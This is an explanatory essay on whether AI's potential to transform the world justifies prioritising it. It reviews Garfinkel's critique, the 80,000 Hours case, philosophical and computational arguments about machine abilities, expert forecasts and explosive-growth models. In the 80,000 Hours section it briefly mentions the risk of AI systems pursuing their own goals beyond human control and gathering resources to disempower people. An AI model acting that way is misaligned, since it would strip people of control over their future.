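# Could AI change the world permanently, and would that justify giving it priority?

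## The argument from the size of the change

Anyone who wants to do good with a career or a donation has to choose among causes such as pandemics, nuclear war, poverty, factory farming, and the development of artificial intelligence (AI). A common argument for putting AI at or near the top is based on the size of the change it could bring. Machines could in principle do everything people do, and a world with such machines would differ from today's as much as industrial society differs from what came before it. On this view, AI should therefore be a priority.

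Richard Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) calls this the "argument from large impacts". The paper distinguishes at least six arguments for working on AI safety, ordered roughly from most specific to most general, and puts this one last. Much of its appeal is that a person can accept it without any opinion on how future AI systems will work or what exactly might go wrong with them. The weaker version requires only that AI cause an economic jump at least as big as the industrial revolution. Ngo also gives a stronger version, in which AI makes humans the second most intelligent species on the planet and so likely to lose control of their future.

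The person who set the weaker version out most carefully did so in order to criticise it. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, spoke in 2018 at EA Global: London, a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out by evidence and argument where a given effort does the most good. AI then took a small share of the movement's money (about 5% of the grants of Open Philanthropy, its leading funder), but career advisers were recommending the field and quite a few people were thinking of moving into it. Garfinkel, in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, offered them this summary of the intuitive case:

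1. The future is what matters most. An impact that carries forward to later generations is likely to be more pressing, ethically, than one that affects only the world today.
2. Technology is likely to make the world very different, as it has already done over the past thousand years.
3. Among the technologies that could bring especially large changes, AI stands out.

The conclusion is that working on AI is a very good way to have leverage over the future.

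The argument depends on two inferences. The first is that if machines can do what people do, the world will be different in kind. The second is that because this change is very large, working on it is a good use of a career or money. These inferences need different evidence. Economics and history bear on whether capable machines would remake the world, but a person can be certain that they would and still not know what to do about it.

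### Longtermism and transformative AI

The premise about the future comes from longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important reasons for choosing one action over another. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill go further in *The case for strong longtermism*. According to Elliott Thornley's summary, they argue that impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today, both for how good those actions are and for what we should do. Garfinkel claims only that if you could have a lasting impact, it would probably matter more than one that doesn't last, though his phrase "what matters most" sounds like the stronger view. The premise ranks lasting effects above passing ones, but it gives no reason to think we can have lasting effects.

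The premise about AI needs some measure of "especially large". The usual one comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written when he led Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He suggested asking what the most significant developments in history were, and whether anything in a given field could compare. He expected the answer to be no for most causes, but saw a serious possibility that AI could compare. He defined transformative AI, roughly, as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Two such transitions have happened in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, so he thought it a mistake to dismiss a third as unprecedented.

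Karnofsky knew that this left a great deal to judgment. He added a more detailed definition, which AI meets if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- It can perform, without human help, all the necessary functions of human scientists in developing some technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can perform, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs worldwide or for over half of all wages.
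- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Karnofsky said that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. The detailed definition, which is in terms of jobs and wages, concerns what machines can do and what they cost, while the rough one concerns what happens to civilisation. Getting from the first to the second requires a prediction about how economies respond to cheap machine labour, which is the first of the two inferences in Garfinkel's summary.

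People often confuse transformative AI with artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as they do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. Karnofsky wanted a less restrictive term than AGI because AI could transform the world without being general. A system that analysed the scientific literature, generated hypotheses and designed experiments, for example, might speed up science enormously while lacking many other human abilities. An AGI could also conceivably leave the world much as it was, though Karnofsky thought this unlikely.

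In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition of the term misunderstood it, perhaps because it sounds like the "4th industrial revolution" of popular discussion, which typically means something much smaller. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed much more just after the industrial revolution than during the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the supposed second and third industrial revolutions. An AI boom on the scale of the personal computer would be far too small to count as transformative. Muehlhauser was explaining the term, and did not defend the view that AI has a reasonable chance of causing such a change within decades, which he called "very contentious".

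*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions, including Karnofsky's, and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous. Even with the two revolutions as a reference point, it is unclear what would make a change "comparable". Muehlhauser's chart helps a little, since one can ask whether the same six curves would bend as sharply again. The claim that AI *stands out* is also hard to assess. AI Impacts, a research group that published its own reconstruction of the argument in 2021, asks what counts as one development, and whether "modern science" or a single tweak to an algorithm would qualify. The more inventions people group under one name, the bigger the development looks, and the name "AI" covers a great many inventions.

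### From a large change to a good choice

Garfinkel accepted most of this argument. He found the reasons for attending to the future compelling, expected the far future to be very different from the present, and thought AI very likely to be one of the most transformative technologies. It seemed to him at least physically possible that machines will eventually do everything humans do, perhaps far more capably, and he was confident that a world with such machines would look pretty different from this one.

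Garfinkel denied that any of this makes AI the thing to work on. Electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel all changed the world, but it is very difficult to imagine what individuals early in their development could have done to make a lasting and foreseeably positive difference. His best-known example is an Englishman in 1780 who wants to make industrialisation go well. He concluded that long-term importance is perhaps necessary for leverage but certainly not sufficient.

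Leverage is the power of a person or group to make a lasting and foreseeable difference to how something turns out. Garfinkel's account of leverage has three conditions, and a change can meet any two without meeting the third.

The outcome has to be one that people can influence, and some features of a technology are nearly inevitable. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the talk observed that someone who tried to make a triangular wheel would not have got far, so nobody could influence the shape of wheels.

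The result also has to last. This is a hard test, and Garfinkel admitted that it can seem callous, because a war that is mid-sized by historical standards kills a great many people, yet it is not clear that it would have a big effect on the very long run.

Somebody acting now also has to be able to foresee whether the change would be good or bad. A founder who could fix an institution in place for a thousand years would need to guess what will be good in circumstances utterly unlike the present. If that guess is no better than chance, the power to make things last is of little use to anyone trying to do good.

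The size of the change is not one of these conditions. It matters once they hold, because the same influence is worth more when the change is larger. So the argument needs another premise, roughly that there are feasible ways to improve the long-term effects of AI development. Ngo credits Garfinkel with noticing the omission and offers a reply, which he labels a personal guess. He argues that AI will probably develop faster than industry did and that power will be more concentrated during the transition, so the long-term effects will be easier to influence. This is reasonable, but concentrated power is easiest to use for those who hold it. An outsider with a modest donation, or a graduate choosing a first job, might have less influence than in a slower transition with power more widely spread.

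In other replies on the forum, one commenter argued that the comparison with steam fails because there is a serious chance that an AI accident will kill everyone, and safety research and policy could reduce that chance. Another thought that powerful AI, unlike wheels, could take many different forms, with none guaranteed to win, so choices made now might shape what comes later. Both are good points. Extinction would be permanent, and few people would doubt that it was bad. If many designs are possible, the outcome is open. But both points rely on claims about AI in particular that don't follow from the size of the change, so these replies in effect make a different argument.

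Garfinkel himself had made that move. Later in the same talk, he discussed three more concrete worries (political instability, the locking-in of early decisions, and accidents) and found the published case for each incomplete. He still told his audience that he was fairly optimistic about AI as an area to work in. He knew of no cause with high assurance of long-term impact, but AI at least had plausible routes to it and was extraordinarily neglected, which put it "head and shoulders above most areas you might choose to work in". In answer to a question, he said that one can put a fairly clear lower bound on how useful work on nuclear war or pandemics is likely to be. He still thought AI was possibly or probably the most promising area of all, even though he could not give such a bound for it.

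Garfinkel kept to this position two years later. In the question-and-answer thread *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at 0.1% to 1%, which was low by the standards of his field but, he thought, "more than high enough to justify a lot of work and concern". In the interview that prompted the thread, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he was comfortable encouraging a machine-learning researcher with an interest in the long term to take up AI safety but, given the state of the arguments, not telling someone with a bent for biology to give up work on biological risks and switch. He added in a postscript that society should spend at least five times as much on long-term AI safety and governance research as it had on *The Boss Baby*, a 2017 film whose production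 and marketing had by his reckoning cost quite a bit more than the world had ever spent on that research.

"Should AI be a priority?" therefore covers two questions: whether society neglects the subject, and whether one more person should choose it over the best alternatives. The first is much easier to answer. The argument from size is weakest when AI and the alternatives are closely matched.

### The argument as 80,000 Hours now makes it

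The argument is still in use, in a repaired form. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, ranks the challenges of advanced AI as the most pressing problems facing humanity. The current statement of its reasons, 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, has five steps:

1. AI could replace human labour in some of the most economically valuable fields.
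2. This could set off the next radical transformation of society.
3. The transformation could be extremely rapid and dramatic, especially if AI systems speed up AI research itself.
4. It would raise major challenges, including existential risks, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future.
5. Work on these challenges is tractable (more effort would solve a worthwhile part of the problem) and neglected (few people are making that effort).

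The steps about labour, transformation and speed serve the same purpose as Garfinkel's premises about technology and AI, but they also supply a mechanism. AGI here means AI that can compete with people on almost all cognitive tasks "or at least the most economically valuable ones", which is slightly looser than the usual definition. The argument doesn't include the premise that the future matters most. It needs that premise less because its list includes extinction, which would also be a catastrophe for people alive today.

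In the simple version of the argument, the size of the transformation is the reason to work on AI. 80,000 Hours instead treats the transformation as a condition that makes particular dangers more likely and harder to handle. AI systems can more easily gather the resources to disempower people if companies have already given them crucial roles in the economy, and new weapons may arrive faster than defences. Some of the dangers could arise without the transformation, since an AI system good only at biological research could help somebody make a pathogen.

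The last two steps add what the simple version lacks. Step 4 lists outcomes: AI systems with their own goals that people cannot control, small groups with unprecedented power, easier access to weapons of mass harm, a new population of beings whose welfare may count, and conflict among great powers. The worst of these would clearly be bad and could be permanent, which goes much of the way toward meeting two of Garfinkel's conditions, foreseeability and duration. Step 5 addresses whether anyone can change the outcome.

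80,000 Hours still partly relies on the simple version of the argument. One objection is that AI is just another general-purpose technology, like steam or electricity, which is used across the whole economy and prompts many further inventions. 80,000 Hours replies that AI could then be as impactful as the steam engine, and that "that alone would be a big deal". That is true, but Garfinkel uses the steam engine as his example of a big change that nobody could steer. To justify giving AI priority, 80,000 Hours therefore needs its further argument that AI may differ from all earlier technologies.

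The support for step 5 is also uneven. On neglect, 80,000 Hours finds that far fewer people work on the gravest AI risks than on climate change or public health. On tractability, its main general reason is that humans are choosing to design and deploy these systems and so have some influence over how things go, but the same was true of steam engines. It adds that AI companies face pressure to move fast and that politicians focus on the next election, so work on the risks may go undone unless people outside those incentives do it. That is a reason to expect gaps, but whether an extra person could fill one with lasting effect depends on the details of each risk, which 80,000 Hours covers in separate articles.

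## Whether machines can match and exceed human abilities

The argument from size starts from the claim that machines could do everything people do. Garfinkel accepted that this is physically possible, which is the weakest sense of "could". A stronger claim is that people could build such machines with the time, money and data they are likely to have. An even stronger claim is that they will probably do so by a given date. The argument from size needs more than physical possibility, because nobody should choose a career based on a machine that no one can build.

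### The argument from physical possibility

The argument has four steps:

1. The human brain is a physical system.
2. That system, together with the body it controls, produces everything people can do.
3. Nothing in known physics reserves those abilities to biological matter.
4. So some machine could have them.

Brains are matter arranged in the right way, so no law of nature prevents matter from having human abilities. This conclusion is modest because it leaves open what the machine is made of, what it costs and how long it takes to invent. Even a laboratory-grown imitation of a brain would count as such a machine.

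Most people who use the argument have digital computers in mind, so they also need the premise that a computer can reproduce whatever the brain does. The boldest support for this premise comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who proposed in 1985 that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. (For quantum systems it would have to be a quantum computer.) This conjecture about physics is unproven, as Landgrebe and Smith (2026) point out in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They are right, but the premise doesn't need a claim that strong. A chess program can beat the world champion without simulating his brain, and a computer would not have to simulate an accountant to do an accountant's work.

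Someone who believes in an immaterial soul may reject the first or second step. The best-known philosophical objections leave those steps alone.

The logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains a true statement that cannot be proved within the system. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), John Lucas argued that a computer running a program amounts to such a system, but a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, so a mind is more than any program. Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and later books, and concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can reproduce. If he is right, the premise about computers is false. Step 4 could still be true, because a machine that used the same process might have the same abilities.

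The usual reply to Lucas and Penrose is that a mathematician can be sure the statement is true only after establishing that the system is consistent, and nobody can do that for a system as complicated as their own reasoning. People also contradict themselves, so it is far from obvious that a consistent system is the right model of a mind.

Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that skill does not consist of following rules. An experienced carpenter responds to a situation as a whole, with a body and a lifetime's familiarity with the world, and nobody could write down most of what she relies on. Dreyfus was criticizing the AI of his day, which relied largely on explicit facts and rules. He denied that programmers could reach step 4 by writing rules, but he allowed that someone might in principle build an artificial agent with a body, using components enough like ours. Developers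 now train systems on enormous numbers of examples instead of writing rules. His point about bodies still partly applies, since even 80,000 Hours, which expects AI to do almost any work people do, calls today's robots "very rudimentary".

John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that running a program can't be enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters, which he cannot read. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. But the thought experiment assumes perfect performance. If Searle is right, a machine might still do every job in the economy without understanding any of them. That lack of understanding could matter a great deal for whether anyone can wrong the machine while hardly affecting whether it changes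 the world.

Recent scepticism mostly concerns what people can build. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts the arguments by the kind of limit alleged. Penrose argues that no computer could do the task at all. Surprisingly many of the other arguments concern learnability, the claim that a machine could have the ability but nobody could train it into one with a feasible amount of data.

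### Enough hardware, and then the software

Suppose that the right program exists. How powerful a computer would it need? Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and gave his estimates in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is an addition, multiplication or similar step on a pair of numbers. He considered four methods:

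- **Mechanistic.** Model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what it can do. In the simplest version, this means multiplying the number of synapses (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) by how often a signal crosses each one (0.1 to 1 times a second) and by the operations it takes to capture the effect (1 to 100). The product is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
- **Functional.** Take a part of the brain whose work machines can already approximate, such as the retina or some of the visual cortex, and scale up to the whole.
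- **Limit.** Combine the brain's energy budget with Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy cost for erasing a bit of information. This gives an upper bound on the computation required.
- **Communication.** Use the amount of information that moves around the brain as evidence of how much it can process. Carlsmith discusses this one only briefly.

He put most weight on the mechanistic estimates. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. These are estimates of how much computing power would be enough, and a cleverer design might need far less. He also warned that "the science here is very far from settled" and that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low numbers.

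In 2020 a chip that cost about $10,000 could perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so ten of them would have reached his central figure for about $100,000. This comparison overstates what the chips could do, because a computer also needs enough memory and has to move information fast enough. Still, it suggests that raw computing speed was no longer the obvious obstacle.

Carlsmith repeatedly says that the software needed to match human abilities may be very hard to create. AI developers now get software by training, which means running a system many times on data and adjusting it as they go. Training takes far more computation than using the finished system. One image-recognition network in his report needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Training produces software that nobody would otherwise have known how to write. Estimates of the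 brain's computing power cannot settle whether it can produce software with the full range of human abilities.

### A claimed proof that training cannot work

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that machines cannot match or exceed human abilities in practice. They grant that thinking is a form of computation, and so that a machine could think in principle, but they object that this does not show such a machine is possible in practice.

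They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with advantages no real engineer has. Ingenia can draw error-free examples at will, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and may use any machine-learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The standard for success is also very low. Let *B* be the set of possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the human-like ones in situation *s*. Ingenia only has to find, with some reasonable probability, a program that picks a behaviour from *B*ₛ with probability at least |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε. The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing, and the margin ε can be small, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast as situations get more complex.

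Van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that even this is intractable, meaning that the time and data required soon become astronomical as the situations grow more complex. They argue by reduction that if you could do Ingenia's task efficiently, you could also solve a problem that mathematicians already know to be hard. In the hard problem, you receive samples of inputs, each labeled 0 or 1. You are guaranteed that either some short program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss, and you have to say which. If Ingenia had an efficient learning method, you could feed it the samples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program did appreciably better than a coin toss, a perfect program exists, and if repeated attempts failed, none does. But Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that, on standard assumptions, no efficient method can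 solve this problem, so Ingenia cannot have an efficient learning method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that will fail in an enormous number of situations, however impressive it looks.

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that this proof is flawed. The problem is stated in terms of examples of human behaviour, but the proof allows examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including one built to hide its pattern, such as a cryptographic scrambling function. A method might learn human behaviour very well but fail on scrambled data, and it would then be no use for solving the hard problem. The proof therefore shows only that no efficient method can learn everything learnable in principle, which computer scientists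 have broadly accepted since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing "human-like behaviour" in the proof with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also rule out learning to recognise those images, which neural networks have been able to do since 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

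The proof would be hard to repair. Anyone trying would have to define "human-like" precisely and then show that behaviour with that structure is hard to learn. They would also have to deal with inductive biases, a learning method's built-in leanings towards some patterns over others, because the right bias can make an otherwise hopeless search manageable. Arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including unlearnable ones, might not be enough, because people need pen and paper for complicated algorithms, and examples that included the written steps might be much easier to learn from.

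This reply defeats the proof, but it doesn't show that training will succeed, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. In his later taxonomy, he also argues from evolution that if producing creatures that use language were intractable, then either a widely held assumption of complexity theory is false or their appearance on Earth was an exponentially unlikely accident. The argument is suggestive, but evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, and a process can be tractable in the theorist's sense yet too expensive for any company.

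Landgrebe and Smith reach a similarly bleak conclusion with a different argument. They are strict materialists who say that even if a brain could be computed from the right equations, nobody can get those equations. Simulating a brain from physics would mean specifying the initial state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with everything the brain exchanges with its surroundings.

Landgrebe and Smith also think that learning from data cannot fill the gap, because human life is non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if one long run has the same averages as all its possible runs. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round of a gamble multiplies your wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. Average wealth across all possible gamblers grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, but a typical single gambler loses about 5% a round,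 since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. Landgrebe and Smith think that human affairs are non-ergodic in much messier ways, so past examples are never a fair sample of what comes next, and a low error rate on them does not guarantee a low error rate on new cases.

The warning about guarantees is sound, but the lack of a guarantee does not show that something is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic situations without preparation. It does so without a complete mathematical model of itself or its surroundings, and natural selection produced it without one. They answer that computers can only run algorithms, and that every algorithm implements a mathematical model. But a model good enough to choose a sensible response could be far simpler than a complete model of a person who would choose the same response.

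### Why machines that matched people would exceed them

A program that matched the abilities of a good engineer would still have large advantages over her, because it could run faster and the company that owned it could copy it. 80,000 Hours reports estimates that it might be feasible to run anywhere from thousands to hundreds of millions of copies at once, a range that mainly reflects how uncertain the estimates are. One reason to expect many copies is that a computer powerful enough to train a system has far more capacity than a single copy needs. Developers could also tune different copies for different specialities, while an engineer would need years to learn a second one.

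According to Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, the storage and speed of computers mean that even the first "human-level" AI would be "quite superhuman in many ways". Garfinkel similarly suggested in his interview with Lempel and colleagues that if AI systems take over tasks gradually, then by the time one system can do everything a person can, it may have been far better than people at most of those things for some time.

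All of this could be true even if machines never had better ideas than the best humans. But nobody has given a good reason to think that human ability is the limit. Human brains have to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and natural selection shaped them for survival and reproduction, not for proving theorems. In chess and Go, where the difference can be measured, machines passed the best players and kept improving.

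How far machines might exceed people is much less clear, and will vary from task to task. In noughts and crosses, for example, people can already play perfectly, so a machine can't do better. Non-ergodicity is a bigger obstacle to exceeding people than to matching them because, as Landgrebe and Smith note, even an exact simulation of a brain would not predict an open environment. A superhuman forecaster of wars or markets might therefore be only somewhat better than a good human one. Machine abilities are also uneven. Our World in Data gives the example of an AI that made a photorealistic picture of a horse in seconds but gave it five legs.

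### The record so far

AI systems' scores on difficult tests have risen fast. In mid-2023, according to 80,000 Hours, the best systems did only slightly better than random guessing on GPQA, a set of PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Since early 2025, many have beaten human experts, some by a large margin. The web data used to train some of those systems may have included the questions or the answers.

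High test scores can mislead, and Landgrebe and Smith make a good case for distrusting them. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering on which leading systems scored near 80%. OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026 after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had often failed. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and several developers' models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a broken test can't show whether the ability is present or absent. But they do predict that machines will fail on tests whose material is constantly renewed and absent from the training data.

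The International Mathematical Olympiad comes fairly close to such a test, because its organisers set new problems every year. 80,000 Hours notes that several AI models have reportedly performed at gold-medal level there, which counts against the prediction. But new problems can resemble old ones, so the Olympiad doesn't fully test how well AI copes with the unfamiliar.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that models still have some success on tests that resist contamination, though less than on other tests. SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench designed to limit contamination, came out in 2025. Leading models scored about 23% on it at release, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the drop came from longer and harder tasks, but a system that could only repeat its training data should have scored close to zero.

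Long, open-ended work is harder for AI. 80,000 Hours cites evidence that AI systems can outperform people at AI research tasks, at least within a two-hour limit. It also repeats a senior Google engineer's report that Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, took one hour to prototype a system for which her team had spent a year exploring approaches. But it says AI can't reliably do most work that takes days or longer. Landgrebe and Smith say language models are very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output.

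One engineer's prototype is weak evidence, and her team's year of exploration may have helped her describe what she wanted. But all of this fits a pattern in which AI does best when someone else has posed the problem and the answer can be checked quickly. Olympiad problems and GPQA questions have definite answers, so high scores on them are weak evidence of the judgment a research project also requires about which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. The work that remains for people includes some of what matters most to the argument from size, which depends heavily on machines that can do science.

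### When experts expect such machines

Forecasts depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date for every occupation becoming fully automatable was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and were reacting to the wording. The answers are also unstable over time. In a survey a year earlier, the 50% date for tasks was 2060.

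Other definitions should be easier to meet than "every task". According to Our World in Data, human-level AI typically means software that can carry out at least 90% or 99% of the economically relevant tasks people do, and a less demanding definition covers only the work a person could do remotely at a computer, which excludes robotics. 80,000 Hours defines AGI as AI that can compete with people at the most economically valuable cognitive tasks, and finds it "surprisingly plausible (though far from guaranteed)" that such systems will arrive within a decade.

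The researchers in the AI Impacts survey also answered in 2023, when the best systems still scored close to chance on GPQA. That is a reason to move their dates earlier, though perhaps by less than the test scores alone would suggest, because AI systems have had trouble with long, open-ended work. For deciding when to act, a range of dates from the late 2020s to well past mid-century is a better guide than any single median.

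## Whether such machines would make the world different in kind

In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel was confident that a world with such machines would look very different from ours, but he said little about why. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) argued that AI is starting to become a general-purpose technology, as electricity and the digital computer did. Such technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics, but very gradually and unevenly, because many frictions hold back an invention's effects.

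Garfinkel thought AI could also become a revolutionary technology, one that changes the basic character of human life. Electricity brought light, motors and refrigerators, but most people still had to work for a living. The agricultural and industrial revolutions changed what most people did all day, and they were the closest comparisons he could find for AI eventually replacing human labour in most domains.

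People who call AI "just like electricity" often have in mind a tool that helps with part of a job, while their opponents have in mind a machine that does the whole job. AI could be the first and later become the second. The difference matters because in many economic models, automating the last few tasks has a larger effect than automating all the others.

### Why machine workers could speed up growth

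The case that AI would make the world different in kind starts with a theory about the distant past, which the economist Michael Kremer set out in 1993. A larger population has more ideas, and because any number of people can use the same idea at once, everyone's technology improves. For most of history, better technology also produced more food, which allowed the population to grow and have still more ideas.

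In the simplest version, let *A* be the level of technology. If each person has the same chance of a useful idea, technology grows at a rate proportional to the population. If the population is in turn proportional to what technology can feed, the growth rate of technology is proportional to *A* itself:

(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *cA*, where *c* is a constant.

Under ordinary compound growth, every doubling takes the same amount of time, but here each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, and infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. Nobody expects technology to become infinite, so the equation has to stop holding at some point.

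Growth seems to have stopped accelerating when richer people began having fewer children. From around 1900, more output no longer meant more people, and output per person in the leading economies has settled into growing about 2% a year. A society can't spend its output on more adults the way a company can spend its profits on more machines and buildings.

AI workers could make the world different in kind. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider an economy in which machines can do every job that people do. Output is *Y* = *AK*^β, where *K* is the stock of everything that money can buy, which now includes workers. The exponent β is the percentage by which output rises when *K* rises by 1%. If you could copy every factory and every worker, *K* and output would both double, so β should be about 1.

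Technology also improves, because some of the new workers do research, but the returns to research diminish as ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate, from earlier work on the US economy, that a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises technology by about 0.32%. Growth accelerates if β and 0.32 add up to more than 1, so any β above 0.68 is enough. With β equal to 1, doubling every input would eventually multiply output by about 2.5 (2 to the power 1.32), leaving more to invest in the next round.

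Tom Davidson examined a range of such models for Open Philanthropy in 2021. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate. They report that he tentatively gave it a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu judged explosive growth "about as likely as not" if AGI arrives this century, and called any estimate below 20% unreasonably low.

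They also asked what would happen if technology stopped improving and only the number of AI workers grew. They took Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, assumed software as efficient as the brain, and found that the equivalent of one worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 hardware prices. In their model, the economy would then grow by 30% a year if it saved a fifth of its output, which Western countries have often done. If matching the brain takes ten times the computing power, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices, though prices were halving roughly every two and a half years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies. Such growth would also require many more chips, since the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run perhaps 100 million such workers at most.

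The theory is meant to apply to both Stone Age populations and data centres, which raises the question of how far to trust it. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge a reasonable debate about whether the historical data are reliable and fit the theory, and Garfinkel contributed to that debate in 2020. But the argument about AI could hold even if the theory is wrong about ancient history, because it mainly depends on whether an economy would grow faster if it could buy workers.

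A more serious worry is that standard growth models may overstate the effect of adding very large numbers of researchers. They assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds progress by a constant proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls that extrapolation implausible, because extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into useful tasks, run them at the same time and combine the results. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The essay still predicts that automated research will probably produce a technological explosion.

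Newer models include the effect of research in one field on research in others. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth becomes explosive if two feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In one loop, discoveries in each field speed up research elsewhere, and in the other, higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, where output heads to infinity. Bottlenecks do not change this result if the automation of tasks "advances sufficiently fast", and much of the dispute is about whether it will.

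### The work that machines leave over

Suppose making a chair takes ten steps, each an hour's work, and none can be skipped. One worker makes a chair in ten hours. Then someone invents a machine that does nine of the steps instantly and for free. If the worker spends all her time on the remaining step, she makes ten chairs in ten hours instead of one. Making the machine better at its nine steps can't raise her output any further.

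The same arithmetic applies to an economy that needs its tasks in fixed proportions. If people still have to do a fraction *f* of the work, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/*f*. Automating 90% of the work raises output at most tenfold, automating 99% raises it at most a hundredfold, and only full automation removes the limit. The gain also depends on people moving to the remaining work. If ten workers each know only one step and machines take over nine of the steps, the tenth worker still spends an hour on each chair, so the workshop produces no more than before.

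Real economies are more flexible than this. People can make do with fewer haircuts if other things get cheap enough. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 for fixed proportions and rises as things become easier to replace with one another. If automated work is unlimited and freed labour spreads evenly over the remaining work, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives a limit of (1/*f*)^(1/(1 − σ)) when σ is below 1.

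| Share of work left to people | Largest rise in output, σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 89 times | 400 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed the general version of this argument for AI. In their model, essential tasks that resist improvement can hold back growth even when nearly everything else is automated. Explosive growth could still happen, but only if AI completely took over the production of both goods and ideas.

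Erdil and Besiroglu think the bottleneck argument is weaker than its supporters suppose. Estimates of σ, which measures how easily capital replaces labour, range from 0.45 to 0.87 for the US economy. At those values, enormous gains are possible even if people still have to do a sizeable share of the work. But those estimates may be the wrong ones to use, because they partly reflect firms automating tasks that workers used to do. Separate tasks could be much harder to substitute for one another than capital and labour appear to be.

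Even the strictest row of the table allows a big change. By common estimates, average income in Britain is somewhat more than ten times what it was in 1800, so a tenfold rise would roughly match the gains there from industrialisation and everything since. Its significance depends on how long it takes. A tenfold increase over a century adds about 2.3% a year to growth, and few people would notice a break, but the same increase over ten years means growth of about 26% a year.

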